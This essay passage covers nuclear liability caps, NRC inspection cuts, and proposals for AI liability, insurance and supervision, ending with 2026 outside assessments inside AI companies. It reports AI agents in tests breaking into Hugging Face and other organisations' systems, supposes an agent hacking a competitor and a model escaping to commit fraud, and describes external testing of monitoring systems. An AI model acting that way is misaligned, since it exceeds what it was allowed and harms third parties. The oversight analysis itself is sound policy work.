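The premium includes a 5% surcharge that the government may add. Without it, owners would owe $158 million per reactor, for a total of $15.5 billion. The total also changes with the number of reactors. Owners plan to restart three closed reactors, in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Iowa, which would add almost $500 million. Victims might have to wait for much of the money, because owners don't have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor a year. At that rate, collecting the full premium takes almost seven years.

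The larger premium gives operators a much stronger reason to watch one another. A company with 20 reactors would owe $3.3 billion after an accident at any plant in the country. Suppose again that each reactor has a different owner and a one in 20,000 yearly chance of an accident that triggers the full premium. Eliminating the risk at the other 94 reactors would now save each owner about $780,000 a year in expected premiums, compared with $14,750 in 1978, which is a large increase even after allowing for inflation. But eliminating the risk at its own reactor would still save an owner only about $8,300 a year in expected premiums.

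For a reactor that generates less than 100 megawatts, the cap is still $560 million, as it was for a large plant in 1957, although consumer prices have risen about elevenfold. The operator has to buy at most $74 million of insurance, and the federal government would pay the rest. These terms would apply to, for example, a plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors. The phaseout of government indemnity that Congress began in 1975 never applied to the smallest reactors, which some companies now hope to build in large numbers.

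### How much the cap is worth to operators

In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated how much the cap subsidizes operators. They used the premiums for private liability cover to infer how likely insurers thought a claim was, and combined this with an estimate of the worst possible accident. They arrived at about $22 million a year per reactor under the 1988 cap. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in the calculation, which reduced the estimate to about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put the subsidy at about $600,000.

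For today's 95 reactors, these figures would total roughly $2.1 billion, $220 million and $57 million a year. At the electricity price used earlier, they range from about a month's revenue per reactor to less than a day's.

Even without errors, estimates like these can differ widely, because economists can infer little about the worst accidents from insurers' prices. If an insurer covers the first $500 million of damage and expects one accident in 20,000 years to use up the policy, its expected payout is $25,000 a year whether that accident causes $1 billion of damage or $90 billion. With liability capped at $16.3 billion, the subsidy is zero in the first case and about $3.7 million a year in the second. Economists have to guess how bad the worst accidents could be, because no American reactor has had one.

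The likelihood of a disaster is just as uncertain. If the annual chance of a $90 billion accident is one in a million instead of one in 20,000, the subsidy falls from $3.7 million to about $74,000. An accident that large is plausible, since media reports put the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan above $90 billion, although three reactors released radiation there. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar disaster at three American reactors would be capped at a combined $47.8 billion.

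### Would bankruptcy limit liability anyway?

Critics of the Act also argue that capping liability makes operators less careful. Defenders reply that no company could pay for a major nuclear accident anyway, so without the Act the operator would go bankrupt and victims might receive very little.

The reply is right about compensation in many cases. It is much weaker as an answer about safety, because most of the $16.3 billion comes from other companies. Consider an accident that causes $30 billion of damage, and assume that the responsible company owns one reactor and would have no liability insurance without the Act:

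| Responsible company | Victims collect | Company pays after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Worth $5 billion, no Act | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Worth $5 billion, under the Act | $16.3 billion | $166 million |
| Worth $20 billion, no Act | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Worth $20 billion, under the Act | $16.3 billion | $166 million |

The Act helps the smaller company's victims and hurts the larger company's, but it protects both companies from most of what they would otherwise lose. Either company would still lose its reactor, and that loss was also the main financial incentive to take care after Three Mile Island. Bankruptcy reduces the subsidy. If the larger company caused $90 billion of damage, it could pay only $20 billion even without the Act, so the cap would deprive victims of $3.7 billion rather than $73.7 billion.

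Japan's law sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but this neither prevented Fukushima nor ensured that the operator could pay, and the government had to step in. One disaster doesn't show how careful the company would have been under a cap, but it supports the point made by the cap's defenders that an operator with unlimited liability still has limited money. That makes the quality of regulation more important. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, told CNN that the disaster followed years of collusion between the government and the operator, including "self-inspections" that overlooked safety problems.

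### The White House takes control of the NRC

Macfarlane was commenting on changes at the NRC. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the agency to reorganize, reduce its workforce and rewrite its rules. According to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026), the NRC has to decide on an application for a new reactor within 18 months and on a license renewal within 12. If the agency misses a deadline, the order limits the fees it can recover. The order also required the NRC to make its inspection program less burdensome.

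The administration wants to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050, partly to power AI data centers. Its supporters see the NRC as a major reason the United States has completed only three reactors in the past 25 years, while others blame the cost of financing a plant. The agency has become faster. It recently approved construction of a new type of small reactor in 14 months, down from its earlier estimate of 36.

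In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner who had spoken publicly about the importance of the agency's independence. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. ProPublica quotes the White House's explanation that organizations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction." It also obtained records of a meeting that summer about reactor licensing, at which Seth Cohen, a lawyer who had joined the government through Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, told Energy Department officials to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do."

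The White House budget office can now review the NRC's safety rules before they take effect, according to Nilsen. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told her that Trump's orders had "essentially broken the independence of the NRC". Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 to separate the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. The NRC is still a separate agency, but its commissioners now know that the president may fire them if they resist his plans for the industry.

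The agency has also lost more than 400 people in about a year, by ProPublica's count, with departures concentrated among veteran staff and the teams that handle reactor and materials safety. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. The administration's proposed 2027 budget would eliminate another 196 positions and cut funding by 24% for the NRC's inspector general, whose office uncovered the reasons for the delayed shutdown at Davis-Besse.

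A GAO report in October 2026 was less alarming. GAO found that NRC staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), which defends the administration. The NRC dismissed only four people, and about 90% of those who left retired or resigned. Most of the officials and outside parties GAO consulted were not worried about the agency's ability to ensure safety. By spring 2026, new hires had also begun to outnumber departures.

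The agency loses the same expertise whether an experienced inspector retires or is fired, though these figures are inconsistent with a mass firing. GAO thought it was too early to say whether more efficient procedures had made up for the loss of staff.

### Fewer hours and fewer specialists

On March 25, 2026, the NRC's commissioners approved a reduced inspection program for operating reactors. Together with 2025 changes and cuts to security inspections, it reduces routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, his written vote, puts the existing requirement at 2,012 hours a year per site, down from a peak of nearly 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. If the cut applies to that requirement, about 1,250 hours would remain, roughly half the peak.

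Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors, and the cuts fall mostly on specialists who visit:

| Inspection | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 280 hours a year on average | 175 hours every three years |
| How well the plant finds and fixes its own problems | Four people every two years | Two people every three years |
| Emergency preparedness (three procedures) | Every year | Every two years |
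| Cybersecurity | Every two years | Every three years |

Engineering inspections drop from 280 hours a year to an average of 58. The NRC's staff proposed holding the shorter inspection every year. Commissioner Crowell supported that and opposed holding it less often until the agency had evaluated the change. The commission instead adopted Chairman Ho Nieh's proposal to hold it every three years. Nieh thought inspectors could examine engineering work during other inspections, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

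Residents will take over some of the visiting specialists' work. In its instructions to staff, *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the commission calls for extra training where residents need it. But residents are generalists, and those at Davis-Besse missed the corroding reactor lid. Crowell doubted that short courses could turn one kind of expert into another.

Nieh argued that the changes "right-size" the program and reflect the industry's strong safety record, as quoted in Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). There is evidence for this. Crowell, though critical of parts of the plan, agreed that unplanned reactor shutdowns and workers' radiation doses had fallen since 2000. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told staff that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency preparedness produced few findings because operators now managed these areas well.

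But if operators manage an area well because they expect an inspection, few findings are a poor reason to stop inspecting it. Crowell cited an adage taught to new inspectors, "expect what you inspect". The staff had originally planned to abolish the team that reviews how plants correct their problems, arguing that it hadn't produced a serious finding in ten years. Crowell objected that the team's purpose was to make sure plants caught problems before they became serious. The commission kept a smaller version of the team.

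The NRC also raised the threshold for recording minor problems. Inspection reports will therefore contain fewer findings even if plants are no safer, and a plant's record will be harder to compare with earlier years. The NRC says it can increase inspections again if safety performance declines significantly. But with fewer specialists inspecting plants and fewer problems recorded, a decline may take longer to notice.

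Nieh told senators that efficiencies in oversight had saved the agency around $9 million and 40 full-time positions, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*. If that is a yearly saving, the added expected damage would exceed it if less inspection raised the yearly risk of a $90 billion accident by more than one in 10,000 across the country's 95 reactors, or about one in a million at each. Operators also save time and money, which raises the threshold somewhat. Nobody can measure such small changes in risk, so neither side can prove that the cuts are worthwhile or dangerous.

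An NRC employee who criticized the plan to Nilsen did not expect it to cause another major accident, but thought inspectors would miss things. Crowell's main concern came from the history of Three Mile Island, after which investigators concluded that the NRC had been so preoccupied with licensing new plants that it neglected the ones already running. In 2026 the commission told its staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work, as the agency's focus "shifts from oversight to licensing".

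Other rules are changing at the same time. There were 27 rulemakings under Trump's order, according to a September 2026 letter to Nieh published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The letter asked whether the NRC had adequately evaluated their combined effect on safety. The commission has ordered an assessment of the changes and expects to finish it in December 2028.

### A cap in law and inspections at the agency's discretion

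In 2024 Congress extended the cap to 2065 and began the process that led to fewer inspections. In June, a few months after the extension, it passed the ADVANCE Act with support from both parties. The act told the NRC to look for improvements in how it oversees and inspects reactors. The search for savings began with that law, and Trump's order later pushed the agency further. Neither the extension nor the ADVANCE Act made the cap depend on how much inspection remained.

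Any reactor that comes under the Act before the end of 2065 keeps its protection for as long as it operates. One that starts up in 2060 and runs for sixty years would have a liability cap until 2120. Congress could amend the law sooner, but that would require both houses to agree and either the president's signature or a veto override.

The NRC can change its inspection program far more easily. In January 2026 the commissioners decided that such changes would no longer normally need their vote. The staff will instead inform them, sometimes in notes that the agency does not publish. Even the two resident inspectors per plant are only an assumption of the current program, and Morgan Lewis reports that the staff may not require any at the next generation of reactors. Some of those reactors could also be small enough for the $560 million cap, and would then have both less liability and weaker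 inspection than today's plants. The same flexibility would let a future NRC add inspections quickly after a near miss.

The long extension also removes an opportunity to bargain. Metzenbaum could hold out for penalties in 1988 because the Act had expired and contractors wanted it renewed. Legislators who want stricter inspection in return for renewing the cap will not have another deadline for almost forty years.

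Congress has protected one kind of inspection by law. The Atomic Energy Act requires exercises that test the guards at nuclear plants with a mock attack at least every three years, and the 2026 cuts left that schedule in place. But the NRC reduced the current round to one exercise per inspection and let operators write the detailed scenario. In the next round, each operator will run its own exercise while NRC inspectors watch.

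## 2024–2025: writers on AI take up the nuclear model

In 2024, the year Congress extended the nuclear liability cap to 2065, the independent researcher Cristian Trout proposed a similar scheme for AI, with a cap and compulsory insurance but no resident inspectors. In 2025 Peter Wills, who writes on AI regulation, argued for close government supervision of developers, which doesn't require a cap. A few other proposals offered developers protection from lawsuits in return for some kind of oversight.

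### A capped liability for AI catastrophes

Trout would make the developer's liability strict, exclusive and limited for "Critical AI Occurrences", which he defines as events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might identify these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or what was harmed (such as a power grid).

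In nuclear law, a similar definition kept Three Mile Island's victims from using the easier rules Congress had written for them. Trout's definition includes near misses, so an AI accident that almost became a disaster could qualify even if it did little harm. His paper leaves open who would decide whether an accident qualifies.

Under strict liability, the developer could still argue that the victims had wrongfully caused the accident or failed to limit their own losses. Trout argues for holding developers liable mainly because they are the "least-cost avoiders", the parties that can prevent harm most cheaply. Customers can prevent some accidents by using a model carefully, but they have less control as models act more independently.

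Under exclusive liability, victims could claim only from the developer. Insurers would then not risk paying for the same accident under several companies' policies, so they could offer the developer more cover at a lower price. American nuclear law doesn't go this far, since victims can sue a reactor's suppliers even though the money comes from the reactor's fund. Trout's version would presumably also protect a utility that recklessly used a model to run its grid.

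Trout wants to set the cap well above what a developer could pay and require insurance, so that the developer has more at stake than its own assets. He gives $200 billion as an example of a level beyond which more liability would reduce AI development without making it safer. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and the only useful safety measure halves that chance for $20 million a year. With a $200 billion cap and insurance priced to risk, the measure saves $100 million a year in premiums, so the developer buys it. Raising the cap to $1 trillion wouldn't add any safety measures, but it would raise the premium for the remaining risk from $100 million to $500 million, and the developer might then train fewer models.

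But Trout offers no evidence that developers would run out of useful precautions at that point. If the measure cost $300 million a year, perhaps by delaying new models, the developer would adopt it under the $1 trillion cap but not under the $200 billion one.

Anthropic's valuation has also risen above Trout's proposed cap. In a later article, Trout put the valuation at about $60 billion, less than a third of the cap. The valuation reported in 2026 was nearly $2 trillion, about ten times the cap. The cap would now shield most of the company's value from liability, at least on paper.

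### Why Trout would make insurance compulsory

A judgment-proof developer has little reason to insure against claims it could never pay, so Trout would require it to. He adds that competition favors optimists. If ten companies estimate the danger of a new kind of model, the one with the lowest estimate will probably release it first and win the most customers, even if its estimate is the least accurate. Economists call this the winner's curse. Compulsory insurance makes such a company pay in advance based on an insurer's estimate, and insurers tend to charge extra for risks they don't understand.

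Mandatory insurance would also prevent adverse selection, in which the most dangerous companies buy insurance and the safest go without, pushing premiums up. Trout hopes that spreading the risk across all developers would keep premiums low enough for new companies to enter the market.

Trout's fourth reason is that insurers would act as regulators, possibly more effectively than public agencies can at present. He concedes that competition often discourages insurers from taking on this role. An insurer that pays for safety research also helps its rivals, and a customer can take its advice and then switch to a cheaper company. But the losses from an AI catastrophe could be so large that insurers would have to pool their money, as the nuclear insurers did, and a pool would have no rivals. With few past accidents to learn from, the pool would have to work out how a catastrophe might happen. He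 also expects it to monitor developers, fund research and lobby for stricter regulation.

The nuclear pool charged small premiums, and its engineers were concerned about routine radiation claims, so its record supports this hope less than Trout suggests. An AI pool that covered only the first few billion dollars of damage would also have a reason to neglect the worst accidents.

### Surveying experts instead of inspecting companies

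*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed a compulsory government indemnity for AI catastrophes that would be too large for any private insurer to cover. The government can't credibly refuse to help victims or rescue a vital industry after a disaster, so it already bears much of this risk without charging for it.

The old nuclear indemnity fee depended mainly on a reactor's power, but Trout wants one that reflects risk. Developers would pay it for each training run above a certain amount of computation, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. If a run had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $1 billion.

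A government agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do and regularly survey experts, including the developers, on how likely each one is. It would score the answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted.

Suppose the agency asks whether a model of a certain size has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster within five years. Respondents predict on average that 25% of them will say yes, but 40% do. In the standard formula, an answer's score is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. "Yes" therefore scores ln(40/25), or about 0.47, and "no" scores ln(60/75), or about −0.22. An expert who believes the answer is yes will take that as a sign that others believe it too, and will expect "yes" to be more common than people predict. The expert therefore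 expects a higher score from answering honestly, provided they think that most of the others are honest.

Developers would still have a reason to understate the danger, since this could lower their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee, so that they affect only its competitors' fees. That gives the developer a reason to exaggerate the danger. He would also fine developers heavily for colluding, reward whistleblowers, and make sure most respondents were independent experts.

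Trout argues that the survey is better than relying heavily on inspections because he expects it to be cheaper, to keep relations between developers and the government friendlier, and to let companies share what they know about risks without exposing secrets. He adopts the nuclear indemnity but replaces much of an inspector's work with the survey.

However, the survey might not distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. Trout's sample question covers any AI trained with a given amount of computation. If the answer determined the fee, both developers would pay the same for training runs of the same size, which is the flaw he finds in the nuclear fee. He does mention individualized fees, but before independent experts could rate a company, they would need to learn how it works from its disclosures or from someone who had inspected it.

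The government would use some of the fees to support safety research that developers choose to fund. Trout recommends a formula called quadratic financing, which adds the square roots of the private contributions to a project and squares the sum to get the project's total budget. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The formula favors research that several companies find useful.

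Human extinction would leave nobody to compensate. Trout acknowledges that governments too would be judgment-proof in such a catastrophe, so this part of the fee would be a tax on risk rather than insurance.

### Weil's case for punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, also wrote in 2024 about catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for, but he proposed dealing with them through the courts. According to Trout's summary, courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that are correlated with an uninsurable catastrophe. Developers would then pay for part of the larger risk while they still existed and had money.

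If a certain kind of AI accident causes $100 million of damage, and one catastrophe costing $10 trillion occurs for every 1,000 such accidents, spreading the catastrophe's cost across the smaller accidents would add $10 billion in punitive damages to each. A developer that expected this would have a strong reason to prevent even the smaller accidents, and it could not avoid paying by going bankrupt in the catastrophe itself.

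Trout objects that such damages would be unprecedented and might violate constitutional due process. He also expects courts' estimates to vary widely. In the example, a jury would award $100 billion if it expected one catastrophe per 100 accidents, but $1 billion if it expected one per 10,000. Developers might find it less risky to spend money on lawyers than on safety. The smaller accidents may also be hard to identify. If a model behaved well until it caused a catastrophe, courts would have had no earlier case in which to award the damages.

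The last objection is the most serious because it would apply even if judges and juries estimated perfectly. It also affects Trout's hopes for private insurance. In his 2025 article, Trout argues that precautions against insurable catastrophes should also reduce the risk of uninsurable ones to the extent that the two are correlated. His argument depends on a correlation as much as Weil's does, although no jury would have to estimate it.

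The Silkwood ruling gives Weil some support from nuclear law. But his approach would be hard to combine with Trout's government scheme if Congress copied that law's ban on punitive damages that the government would have to pay under an indemnity.

### What other kinds of insurance suggest

By December 2025, Trout worked for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from compulsory AI insurance, though he says the company did not fund his research. In an article that month, he compared nuclear insurance with several other kinds to find out when insurance prevents more harm than it causes through moral hazard.

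He concludes that insurance has the most potential to reduce catastrophes whose victims are not the company's customers. People harmed by an oil spill, for example, can't respond by taking their business elsewhere, as customers of a dangerous product can. Studies he cites suggest that insurance can reduce large pollution accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, but that insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes makes companies less careful.

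In 2024 Trout gave the judgment-proof problem as his first reason for making insurance compulsory, but by 2025 he thought the problem mattered little for the largest developers. He estimated that no company could buy more than about $20 billion of cover, while Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. A company that can already pay a $20 billion claim has no more to lose once it insures against that claim. By the same estimate, at least $180 billion of the $200 billion in his earlier example would have to come from something other than ordinary insurance.

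Trout now relied more on other problems. Developers are racing for customers, and each has too little reason to pay for safety research that would help its rivals. One company's accident could damage the whole industry's reputation, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. He thinks a specialized insurer could correct some of this, but only if Congress or another legislature designed the requirement carefully:

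| | Requirement he expects to achieve little | Requirement he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and companies using AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small ones | Specified catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | None for harms such as biological attacks or failures of critical infrastructure |
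| Eligible insurers | Almost any, including a developer's own subsidiary | Financially strong insurers that don't belong to a single developer |

Trout expects insurers to refuse to cover the larger amount unless the government intervenes. He would have the government encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry form a pool if the developers didn't. The nuclear industry has both a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and a pool, American Nuclear Insurers. Trout prefers a mutual because its owners gain when there are fewer accidents, and because developers could lend it their engineers.

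Insurers told him they might charge 6 to 10% of the policy limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. If the yearly chance of a claim that used up the whole policy were 0.1%, the expected payout would be $2 million a year, so nearly all the premium would reflect uncertainty and overheads. A developer that halved this risk would save the insurer an average of $1 million a year, so it would get a worthwhile discount only if it also reduced the insurer's uncertainty.

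Trout is more confident about insurers' ability to judge rare dangers once they have recognized them. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years. The government's Rasmussen study had put the chance at one in 20,000, and a later review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But if the risk had stayed at one in 400, the chance of no further meltdowns in the roughly 2,000 reactor-years between 1980 and 2002 would have been less than 1%. Either the insurers had been too pessimistic or reactors became much safer after Three Mile Island.

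The insurers also limited how much they risked on that judgment. American Nuclear Insurers now offers $500 million per site, which is less, after adjusting for inflation, than the $60 million available in 1957. If AI insurers were as cautious, their cover might grow much more slowly than the harm models could cause.

Insurers have done much worse with dangers they had not foreseen. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism at no extra charge, and the attacks cost the industry $32.5 billion. Life insurers came through COVID-19 fairly well because they had planned for epidemics, while business-interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout therefore suggests requiring AI insurers to search systematically for new threats.

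Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could tell which AI companies are safer. Trout accepts that this will be difficult but replies that insurers could refuse to cover developers that lack specific protections, as cyber insurers do with customers that don't use multi-factor authentication. He adds that even a crude premium based on a company's size would discourage it from deploying AI too widely. In 2024 he counted reduced activity as a drawback of a higher cap, but by 2025 he thought competition was probably driving activity too high. If so, his earlier case for setting the cap no higher than $200 billion is weaker.

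The liability rule would also affect how a monopoly insurer behaved. Under negligence, courts often judge a company against its industry's usual practice, so the insurer could limit claims by keeping industry standards low. Strict liability would remove this incentive because the insurer would have to pay whether or not the company had met those standards.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, points to a problem that none of these designs solves. If a company in Southeast Asia built a medical chatbot on an American model and harmed patients in its own country, a liability cap passed by Congress might not bind the courts there. Tran considers reactor accidents relatively simple to compensate because their location and victims are fairly clear, even though their effects can last for decades. Damage from AI could spread through many countries and companies before anyone traced it.

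### Supervising developers as governments supervise banks

Trout expects companies to take the least care when they are covered by a national compensation fund that charges everyone the same rate, such as the American oil spill fund, which relies on a tax per barrel. He considers such funds reasonable only when paired with stringent regulation. This comes close to the argument for combining a liability cap with inspectors, though he says he cannot compare insurance in depth with direct government supervision. He thanks Wills in the article for "extensive mentorship".

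Wills proposes the kind of supervision that governments use for nuclear plants and large banks. Supervisors can demand almost any document, attend internal meetings, question staff and decide what to investigate. Without that discretion, the right to information would be much less useful, because a company could prepare for a fixed list of questions. Wills would also let supervisors delay, change, block or reverse the deployment of a model.

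Resident inspectors at an AI company might read the reasoning that models write out before answering, logs of the models' outputs, and the evidence the company's safety team relies on. They would rarely need the training algorithms, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. Bank supervisors usually start by checking whether a bank manages risk well, then examine particular decisions when something looks wrong. AI inspectors could likewise start with the developer's procedures and repeat a safety test if its result surprised them.

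Supervision would have to be continuous. Developers now concentrate their safety tests around the release of a new model, but some of the most serious risks may come from models they are still using only internally. Large American banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the supervisors also carry out longer examinations. A supervisor of AI developers might similarly combine automatic alerts with occasional investigations.

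Supervisors would also need to specialize in one company for long enough to understand it. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight most important American banking groups. Teams of that size at six AI developers would require 90 to 120 people, fewer than the NRC's roughly 150 resident inspectors. The government might still struggle to hire them, since the companies could pay them much more.

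However, supervisors may not need to work inside the company. An inspector has to be at a reactor to notice a leaking pipe or a closed valve, but AI developers work mostly on computers, and supervisors could see much of that work remotely. Bank supervisors do not always work on site either. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stations staff at large banks, while British supervisors generally work from their own offices. An AI supervisor might need to visit mainly to examine a model's internal workings, because moving the model elsewhere would make it easier to steal.

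This is a good argument against stationing inspectors at AI companies as regulators do at nuclear plants, but people may reveal more in person than it assumes. Finance companies make employees discuss business on channels that supervisors can check, but employees can still talk privately in the corridor. Remote supervisors also depend on the company to choose and organize much of the information they receive. Employees of AI companies could report problems to them by phone, but might be more willing to confide in someone they saw regularly, as nuclear workers can with a resident inspector.

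Supervision can also make regulators too sympathetic to the company they oversee, as the NRC feared with its resident inspectors. Bank supervisors have the same problem, and their discretion gives them more opportunity to be lenient. Moving supervisors out of the company's offices would reduce social contact, but they would still talk to the same people for years and might hope to work for them.

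This case for supervision does not require limiting developers' liability. Banking offers a partial precedent for pairing the two. The government insures deposits, which can make banks less cautious, and supervises banks partly to counteract that. But deposit insurance protects a bank's own customers, while a liability cap mainly affects third parties the company might harm.

### Protection from lawsuits in return for certification

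*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more direct exchange, in which developers that a federal body certified as following strict safety practices would have their liability capped. Companies would have to document the capabilities and safety problems they discover throughout development. The paper also calls for independent audits and safety boards with the power to halt a project.

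They call this a "Price-Anderson model" and cite the Act as an example of how caps can encourage companies to adopt safety standards voluntarily. But apart from the license that every reactor needs, the Act has never made a nuclear operator's cap depend on good practice, and the 1957 version protected even reckless companies. The AI proposal would be better for the public in this respect, since a careless developer could lose its protection or never get it.

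One heading in the paper mentions inspections and liability caps together, but the paragraph below it discusses only the cap. The auditors the paper proposes would examine records and models but would not work permanently at the company, unlike government inspectors at nuclear plants. The paper also does not suggest an amount for the cap or say who would pay for damage above it.

Developers may already have a legal duty to do some of what certification requires. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat's owner negligent for not carrying a working radio, although most tugboats didn't carry one. A court could likewise expect an AI company to follow voluntary federal guidance that recommends a plan for halting dangerous development, even if few of its competitors do. A company that followed the guidance would then have a better defense even without a liability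 cap. A certificate would add the most protection where a court might find a company liable despite its precautions.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a different kind of liability relief. Developers could choose to join a private, government-authorized oversight body. If a developer met the body's standards, people harmed by customers' misuse of its models could not sue the developer under tort law. Several bodies could compete, each with its own rules and ways of checking compliance.

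Ball compares AI with electricity and telephone networks. A power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a criminal uses its electricity. He argues that intelligence has so many uses that almost any harm might seem foreseeable to whoever supplies it. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half the money from tort cases, compared with 85% from the federal program for vaccine injuries.

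Ball's proposed relief is narrower than a nuclear cap in one way, because it does not cover the developer's own accidents. If a model escaped during testing and began defrauding people, Ball thinks its developer could and probably should be liable. But the developer would be fully protected from liability for misuse by customers. Someone harmed by a criminal who used a certified company's model would have to sue the criminal, who might have no money, whereas the nuclear scheme at least provides a fund. Kierans and colleagues, by contrast, argue that nuclear operators remain liable when poor security lets someone else cause harm, and that AI developers should stay responsible for misuse too.

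Ball's oversight bodies would resemble INPO, the nuclear industry's private inspectorate, except that they would compete with one another. Competition could produce better methods of oversight, but developers might choose the most lenient body. Ball recognizes this danger and proposes safeguards. The government would still have to notice when a body was too lenient, so it would need some of the expertise that Ball doubts a central regulator could apply quickly enough.

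His protection also depends on separating a customer's misuse from a developer's accident. Suppose a customer tells an AI agent to find out what a competitor plans to charge, and the agent breaks into the competitor's computers. The customer may have expected it to read public websites, while the developer may say the customer should have given clearer instructions. If a court called this misuse, a certified developer would owe nothing, even though the agent broke in without being told to.

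## 2026: outside assessors enter AI companies by agreement

In 2026 outside assessors began working inside AI companies without any of this legislation. The companies admitted them under private contracts, which cannot limit what a developer owes to people it harms.

The first assessment took place in March, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks to probe some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators, usually working in the developer's offices, get much the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee.

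In July, OpenAI agents undergoing an internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the following weeks the public learned that Anthropic and Meta models had also entered other organizations' systems during tests.

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigate how its agents had behaved. The investigators planned to spend two days on site but needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 in credits. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

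From July 21 to August 11, one researcher each from METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's monitoring system. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The researchers were not free to disclose what it had removed. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, which a resident inspector could have done within a day.

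### Two pledges and an accord

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to host outside evaluators. He promised them "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the evaluators were the first step in Amodei's plan to slow AI progress across the whole industry. Developers that agree to slow down will want to know whether their rivals are doing the same, and an assessor inside each company could check.

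The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor and control its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for seeing that problems get fixed.

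The Accord is voluntary and does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also does not require auditors to work on site, so a company could apparently comply by hiring a firm that works only remotely.

Like the utilities that founded INPO after Three Mile Island, the AI companies acted voluntarily and had reasons besides liability. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they presented outside evaluation as a way to make AI safer without slowing it down. They may also have hoped to avoid stricter rules.

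### Seven questions about an assessment

Nine days after the two pledges, GovAI, a research nonprofit, published the paper by Charnock and colleagues. It divides the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions and recommends an answer to each:

| Question | Recommended answer |
|---|---|
| What should assessors examine? | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models behave as intended |
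| How should they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long should they stay? | Continuously |
| When should they come if they cannot stay? | At regular intervals, and after serious incidents or major changes |
| What should the contract settle beforehand? | Access, security, independence and legal protection |
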